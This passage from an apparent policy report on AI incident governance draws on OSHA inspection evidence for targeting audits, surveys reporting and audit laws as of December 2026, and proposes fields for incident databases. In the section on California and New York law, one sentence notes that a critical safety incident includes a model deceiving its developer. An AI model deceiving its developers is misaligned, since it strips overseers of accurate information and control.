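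Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, interprets it more cautiously in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. It relies on the analysis that the researchers specified in advance, which found a 4% fall at inspected workplaces (p = 0.07), just short of the usual standard for significance. A separate study, the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Occupational Safety and Health Administration Site-Specific Targeting*, found no significant effect overall. But it could rule out only reductions larger than 40%, so it does not contradict a fall of 4% or 9%.

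Inspections probably prevent some injuries, but a regulator should not expect an audit to halve a deployer's incidents. If an audit reduced them by 9%, rather than the 50% in the invented example above, the ten audits of deployers with no human review would prevent about two incidents a year, not ten.

### Choosing by predicted injuries or predicted effect

Johnson, Levine and Toffel also estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors elsewhere. They trained two kinds of model on half of the randomised workplaces and tested them on the other half, and repeated this for 250 different splits. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, from data such as its past injuries, industry and working hours. The other predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent, by comparing workplaces the software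 had chosen with similar ones it had not.

Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as its actual programme did by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the finding that a simpler rule, inspecting the workplaces with the highest past injury counts, would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme.

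OSHA had been choosing which workplaces to inspect by their injuries per 100 workers, which gives no extra weight to large workplaces. If an inspection lowers injuries by a similar percentage everywhere, it prevents more injuries at workplaces that have more to begin with. This supports targeting AI audits at the deployers with the highest total expected harm, even when a smaller deployer has a higher rate of harm.

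Nobody has tried these alternative policies, so the gains are estimates. They would be smaller if workplaces became careless when inspections were unlikely. Johnson and colleagues tested this using the cutoffs for OSHA's lists. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. But among workplaces that OSHA did not select, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below. OSHA told workplaces they were on the list only when an inspector arrived, so a published list of AI deployers could have a stronger effect.

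### Objections about size and honest reporting

Large deployers will have more incidents even if they are safer, which is a good reason not to fine a company for a high count. It is a weaker reason not to audit one, because an audit does not have to imply blame. A regulator can use total harm to decide which deployers to audit, and harm per use to decide whether a deployer has been careless.

The more serious objection is that injury rates depend on honest reporting. Levine notes that in the late 1980s, the rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. A regulator relying on those figures would have sent inspectors to plants that had begun to keep honest records. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing by injury rate alone sends inspectors to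 many companies that comply fully, and misses dangerous ones whose low rates come from inaccurate reports.

There is some evidence that companies do not always hide injuries to avoid inspection. Johnson and colleagues found no unusual cluster of workplaces reporting injury rates just below the cutoffs for OSHA's programme, as there should have been if companies were hiding injuries. But the cutoffs usually changed each year and applied to injury rates from two years before, so companies could hardly have aimed for them. OSHA also checked a random sample of reports against companies' logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate reports. An AI regulator that announced it would audit any company with three reported incidents would create a much clearer incentive to report no more than two.

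Random audits can counter that incentive, but a small regulator cannot do many. Suppose an audit costs a deployer $50,000 in staff time, and reporting an incident guarantees one. If the deployer hides the incident, it faces a 2% chance of a random audit, which would uncover the incident. Hiding is cheaper on average unless the fine for concealment exceeds $2.45 million. If the chance of discovery were 10%, that threshold would fall to $450,000. User complaints and court records could raise the chance of discovery without more audits.

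OSHA treats suspiciously good records as a reason to inspect. Its revised programme can select workplaces with rates far below their industry's average, as well as those that failed to submit their figures, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program*. For AI, a low incident count would be suspicious only if it were unusually low for how much the deployer uses its system.

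Another option is to keep reports meant for learning away from the agency that punishes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few reporting systems in other industries succeed at both learning and punishment, since the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. In US aviation, voluntary reports go to a separate system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. A separate system for AI would help most if deployers learn from each other's incidents. But a regulator could not use anonymous reports to decide which deployer to audit, so it would still need a mandatory system for serious harm.

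### Risks that an audit cannot reduce

Suppose a hospital that uses AI for emergency patients is predicted to have 20 incidents next year, and an audit would prevent only 5% of them because the task is difficult. A retailer is predicted to have six, and an audit would prevent half. The audit would prevent one incident at the hospital and three at the retailer, so choosing the deployer with more predicted incidents would prevent fewer of them.

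This problem was small at OSHA. In one of Johnson and colleagues' tests, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 0.8 to 1.0 a year at the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted effect. The difference is well within the margin of error, but choosing by predicted effect showed no advantage. Forecasts of injuries are also easier to check than forecasts of effects. The regulator can count the injuries at uninspected workplaces, but it can never observe the same workplace in the same year both with and without an inspection.

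AI audits may vary more than OSHA inspections in how much they help, and no regulator has run a comparable trial of them. Ten audits a year would be far too few for such a trial. If the audited deployers would otherwise have ten incidents between them, a 9% reduction would prevent less than one. OSHA's programme yielded 16,141 cases in which a workplace's selection was random. An AI regulator would have to pool audits over many years or measure something more common than incidents, such as whether the faults auditors found were still there six months later.

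If an audit cannot reduce the hospital's 20 incidents, the regulator can instead ask the developer for a safer model or limit what the system does without a doctor.

### Reporting and audit laws in December 2026

The main laws on reporting and auditing AI mostly cover the companies that build systems, not the deployers that use them. "Frontier" developers build the most advanced general-purpose models.

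| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure), then investigate and correct | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
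| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Have an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The EU's AI Act still applies from 2 August 2026, but Article 113, as amended in 2026, delays the rules that define high-risk systems. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty to report incidents therefore starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

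Article 73 would help most if contagion or learning explains repeat incidents. It requires a provider to investigate a serious incident and take corrective action, and the national authority to act within seven days of the report. If the added risk fades as in the earlier table, 78% of follow-up incidents are still preventable 15 days after the first incident, and 70% after another seven days. But the 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after the harm. The provider's correction can also protect its other customers. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the duty passes to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

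The California and New York laws also suit contagion, because they require fast reports. In the same example, 95% of the follow-up incidents would still be preventable after New York's 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the start date and deadline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Besides actual harm, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such events should be too rare for regulators to rank developers by risk from the reports, and an ordinary chatbot failure at a law firm would not count.

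Illinois's law is better suited to the explanation that some deployers are persistently riskier than others. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Because these audits do not depend on a past incident, they can identify a risky developer that has avoided incidents by luck. Auditors could also detect uneven reporting if they compare a developer's incident logs with what it reported. But the law does not help a regulator choose which deployers to oversee, because it covers only a few developers and treats them all alike.

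The closest equivalent to the regulator with ten audits is the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A 2026 European Union amendment lets it inspect premises, examine records and appoint outside auditors when it enforces the AI Act against certain companies, including those that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it. The office could therefore inspect companies based on forecast harm, in response to a recent incident, or to check whether reports are complete. But its exclusive authority covers a deployer only if that deployer, or another company in the same group, is also the provider. National authorities remain responsible for a hospital or law firm that buys its chatbot from someone else.

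## What an incident database must record to answer the question

Anyone counting a deployer's repeat incidents must first decide what to treat as one incident. In the AI Incident Database, Incident 20 is a single record that covers unrelated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Incident 889 covers at least 16 collisions involving Actually Smart Summon, which lets Tesla owners call their cars with a phone app. But many other crashes on the database's Tesla page, including several into parked police cars, have their own records.

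Some crashes seem to have two records. Incidents 230 and 353 both appear to describe the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a truck in Florida. Incident 20 appears to include the first known death in a Tesla on Autopilot, which is also recorded as Incident 52. The main date is 30 June 2016 for Incident 20 and 1 July for Incident 52, while another field in Incident 20 gives 7 May. An analyst who used the main dates would see two incidents a day apart at the same company, which would look like contagion.

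### How merging and splitting change the result

Suppose 100 incidents start independently, and every incident directly causes an average of 0.5 more at the same deployer within a few weeks. There are then 200 incidents in total. If editors treat each chain as one episode, the database will contain 100 records and no sign of contagion.

Suppose incidents never cause others, but half of 100 independent incidents get a second record when a lawsuit or recall brings them back into the news. The database then has 150 records, or 1.5 for each real incident. An analyst who mistook the extra records for new incidents would set 1/(1 − n) equal to 1.5 and conclude that each incident directly causes one-third of another incident on average.

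Merging also hides differences between deployers, because a record of 16 collisions counts the same as a record of one. Mengesha and colleagues addressed this by estimating how many harms each record covered. The two records they matched to chatbots and self-harm in 2024 covered two harms. The 12 from 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, presumably because three of them described many users at once.

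### How the main sources count

The AI Incident Database treats a specific event or traceable episode as one incident, and its editors add later news about it to the same record. Around the end of 2022, when the database had slightly more than 400 incidents, its staff introduced variants because they expected generative AI to increase that number sharply. A variant is a new incident much like a known one and gets a lighter record, so an analyst who counted only full incident records could miss these repeats.

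But editors cannot always separate events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains that reports on self-driving cars often group crashes together without the details needed to tell them apart. Atherton and McGregor also allow editors to record both a whole campaign, such as a disinformation operation, and a notable event within it. This helps readers find the event, but an analyst who counted both records would count the event twice.

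The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. To guard against this, the software finds the ten existing events most similar to the new one, and a language model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

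The monitor still splits some incidents across several records and combines others into one. It has a separate record for the closure of NHTSA's Smart Summon investigation, which opened in January 2025, *US Regulator Closes Probe into Tesla's AI Summon Feature After Minor Collisions* (2026). A single record from June 2023, *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023), covers at least 736 crashes. Eleven weeks later, the monitor added *US Investigates Tesla Autopilot-Related Crashes Involving Fatalities* (2023), which covers at least 42 crashes, probably including some from the June record. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older records, so a change in the number of repeats around that date may come from the classification software.

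Allmendinger and colleagues took 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents from this monitor, after trying to remove duplicates. They counted one harmful event or continuous episode, together with any later lawsuits, fines and recalls, as one incident. Their software generally compared only records dated within 45 days of each other, so a recall a year later could still be counted as a separate incident.

The software kept records separate when a match was uncertain, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. That default is sensible for a study of whether companies disclose risks, but in a test for contagion, duplicates look like repeat incidents. An analyst could regroup the records with the opposite default, merging uncertain matches. If signs of contagion remain under both defaults, duplicates are unlikely to explain them.

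### Storing both events and episodes

No single rule suits every test, because some harms have no clear boundaries. *Lessons for Editors* cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. A database could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

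A database could record each distinguishable event separately and give events from the same continuing fault a shared episode number. An analyst could then run every test on both events and episodes. If events cluster in time but episodes don't, the likely cause is a faulty system that stayed in use. If episodes also cluster, one may have led to another.

When sources give only the total number of events, as they do for the Smart Summon collisions, the database could store one episode with the lowest and highest plausible totals and the earliest and latest possible dates. Incident 889, which records those collisions, has a single date, 7 January 2025, which cannot be right for all 16.

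### The proposed record

The table lists what each record, or the deployer's file that contains it, would need to include. "Mandatory reports" means reports that a law could require. Existing laws cover few deployers, and most of those laws do not make the reports public.

| Field | What an analyst cannot do without it | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identity of the deployer, developer and system version | Assemble a deployer's history, or spot a faulty update that reached many deployers | Public records for most names, mandatory reports for versions |
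| When the harm began, when the deployer learned of it, and when someone reported it | Put incidents in order, or check whether the deployer had time to learn | Court filings and crash reports for some incidents, mandatory reports for the rest |
| Amount of use each month | Compare incident rates, or tell contagion from growth | Mandatory reports |
| How someone found the incident | Tell more harm from better detection | Mandatory reports, complaints and news |
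| Links to earlier incidents, with the reason | Tell a repeated fault from a new one that a hurried repair introduced | Investigation reports |
| What the deployer changed, and when | Test whether a repair worked | Recall notices for some products, mandatory reports for the rest |
| When the system entered and left service | Tell learning from a shutdown | Public announcements, permits |
| Deployers with no incidents | Calculate the Poisson benchmark, or find a comparison group | Permits, random surveys |

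### Identity

A company's name is not enough to assemble its incident history, because editors also have to decide who counts as the deployer. The *Tesla* page lists Tesla as both developer and deployer in Incident 52. But the listed deployer is the employee for a 2022 crash that killed a Tesla employee, and the company Taxis G7 for a crash involving a taxi in Paris. Tesla's total as a deployer therefore depends partly on the editors' choices. A separate field for the person using the system would make it easier for editors to choose consistently.

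Even with written definitions, deployers are harder to identify than providers, the companies that build the systems. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label the same incidents, the models' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers.

The identity must also remain usable when a company changes owners. Allmendinger and colleagues assigned a subsidiary's incidents to whichever company owned it at the time, which requires the date of each purchase and sale. If editors merge two entries after discovering they are the same company, that company's incident count can jump without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to note when they downloaded the data.

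They also warn that a product may keep its name from 2022 to 2026 while its underlying technology changes completely. Without version numbers, an analyst might treat two unrelated systems as one that kept failing, and could not check whether incidents at several deployers followed the same update.

### Dates

The AI Incident Database gives each incident one main date. Editors use the date of the event if they can find it, but may fall back on the date of a lawsuit, a recall or a news article. They should explain a fallback date in a note, but an analyst cannot easily sort thousands of incidents by the wording of their notes.

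The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues is a better model because it has separate fields for how precise a date is and whether the harm began on that date or "no later than" it. With those fields, an analyst could test whether a result holds for every order of incidents that the dates allow.

The date when a deployer found out about an incident matters because the deployer could not have learned from the incident before then. For the lawyer with four fabricated-citation cases in 30 days, this date would show whether any of the filings came after a judge's warning. Court records usually contain these dates, so the field would be easy to add for lawyers.

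### Use

Companies often treat usage figures as confidential, but the tests that compare dates need only relative use. A deployer could report that use of its system tripled from one year to the next without revealing how many queries the system answered.

Even a range for the growth in use would help. If use was two to four times as high in the second year as in the first, each incident would have a 2/3 to 4/5 chance of falling in the second year. About 47 to 56 of 70 incidents should then fall in that year, so 65 would still suggest contagion or a rise in reporting. Comparing incident rates between deployers, however, requires actual amounts of use, which a regulator could hold without publishing.

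Some companies already count use in enough detail to calculate an incident rate. *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed* reports that NHTSA compared the collisions with millions of Smart Summon sessions and found a low rate. Monthly session counts would also show whether the rate changed.

### Detection

According to the NHTSA notice, only one of the 16 crashes had reached the agency as a complaint when it opened that investigation. The agency learned of the rest from media reports and other sources. A database that relied on complaints alone would have recorded one crash instead of 16.

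The same problem arises inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Suppose customers report four incidents to a deployer, which then installs a better monitor. The next year, customers report two incidents and the monitor finds eight others. The total rises from four to ten, but customer reports fall by half, which suggests that the system became safer, unless the monitor caught some incidents before customers could report them.

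### Links and changes

Atherton and McGregor let editors mark two incidents as "related" if they share an actor, method or response, but caution that the link does not prove a common cause. To test for contagion, the database must also record why the incidents are linked. For example, the same attacker may have returned, someone may have copied a published method, or a repair to the first fault may have created the second. Editors should record the reason as unknown unless an investigation supports one, because guesses about causes would build an assumed answer into the data.

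Notes about later repairs are optional in the AI Incident Database, so a blank may mean that the deployer changed nothing or that no editor wrote a note. A required field with "no change" and "unknown" as separate options would fix this.

The deployer's file should also include changes that no incident prompted, such as scheduled updates. Otherwise, an analyst might conclude that an incident caused an improvement that would have happened anyway. The file should cover more than software changes, because a deployer may instead hire reviewers or stop an assistant from resetting passwords.

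If the database recorded when each deployer's systems were in service, researchers would not mistake a drop in incidents after a shutdown like Cruise's for a sign that the deployer had learned from earlier ones. They could also tell whether the deployer was already operating before the database began.

### Deployers with no incidents

A list of incidents can't show how unusual repeats are unless we also know how many similar deployers use AI. Suppose a database contains ten deployers with one incident each and five with two. If 40 similar deployers use AI, the Poisson benchmark predicts that about 3.6 of them will have at least two incidents, so five is unremarkable. If 2,000 use AI, the expected number is 0.1, and five would be far more than chance could explain.

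The tests also need a comparison group of deployers without incidents, and a database that adds a firm only after its first incident cannot provide one. California's annual mileage reports include self-driving companies that had no collisions, but there is no equivalent list of law firms that use AI. A random sample of law firms would be enough. If 80 of 200 sampled firms used AI to draft court documents, an analyst could estimate that about 40% of all law firms did, and follow those 80 as a comparison group.

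### Cost and confidentiality

If the extra fields for a full record took an hour per incident, adding them to all 9,001 pooled incidents would take one person about five years. Atherton and McGregor do not even require editors to add missing system names when they edit an old record.

Software could do some of this work. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database to develop a tool that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report. Editors now make these matches by hand, which is slow and can be inconsistent. Using each report's full description as well as its title improved the ranking by 15 to 25 percentage points. However, an editor must still decide whether the report describes the top match or a similar new incident, and that decision is hardest for repeats. Software also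 cannot find usage figures or private repairs that no public source mentions.

Closely following every deployer in a small group would be a cheaper way to start. Detailed records on fifty robotaxi operators and law firms, some with incidents and some without, would be more useful for these tests than thousands of incident reports with no usage figures or repair dates. Fifty deployers would probably still be too few to detect a modest effect, but following them would show which fields companies can supply and how much work each field requires.

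Legal risk gives companies a stronger reason than cost to withhold this information. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a company's written account of a harm may become evidence for people suing it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could help a company learn from incidents, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

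A regulator could receive the sensitive fields and let approved researchers run the tests without publishing each company's record. Companies might still fear that the regulator would use the information against them, so the law would probably have to require them to report. User privacy is a smaller obstacle. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified from logs even after a company removes their names, but the proposed record needs only monthly totals, not conversations.

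McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and would meet less political resistance. A US bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security would give researchers the best data on contagion, since attackers can return or share their methods. It would reveal much less about deployers whose incidents repeat because nobody checks the system's output.
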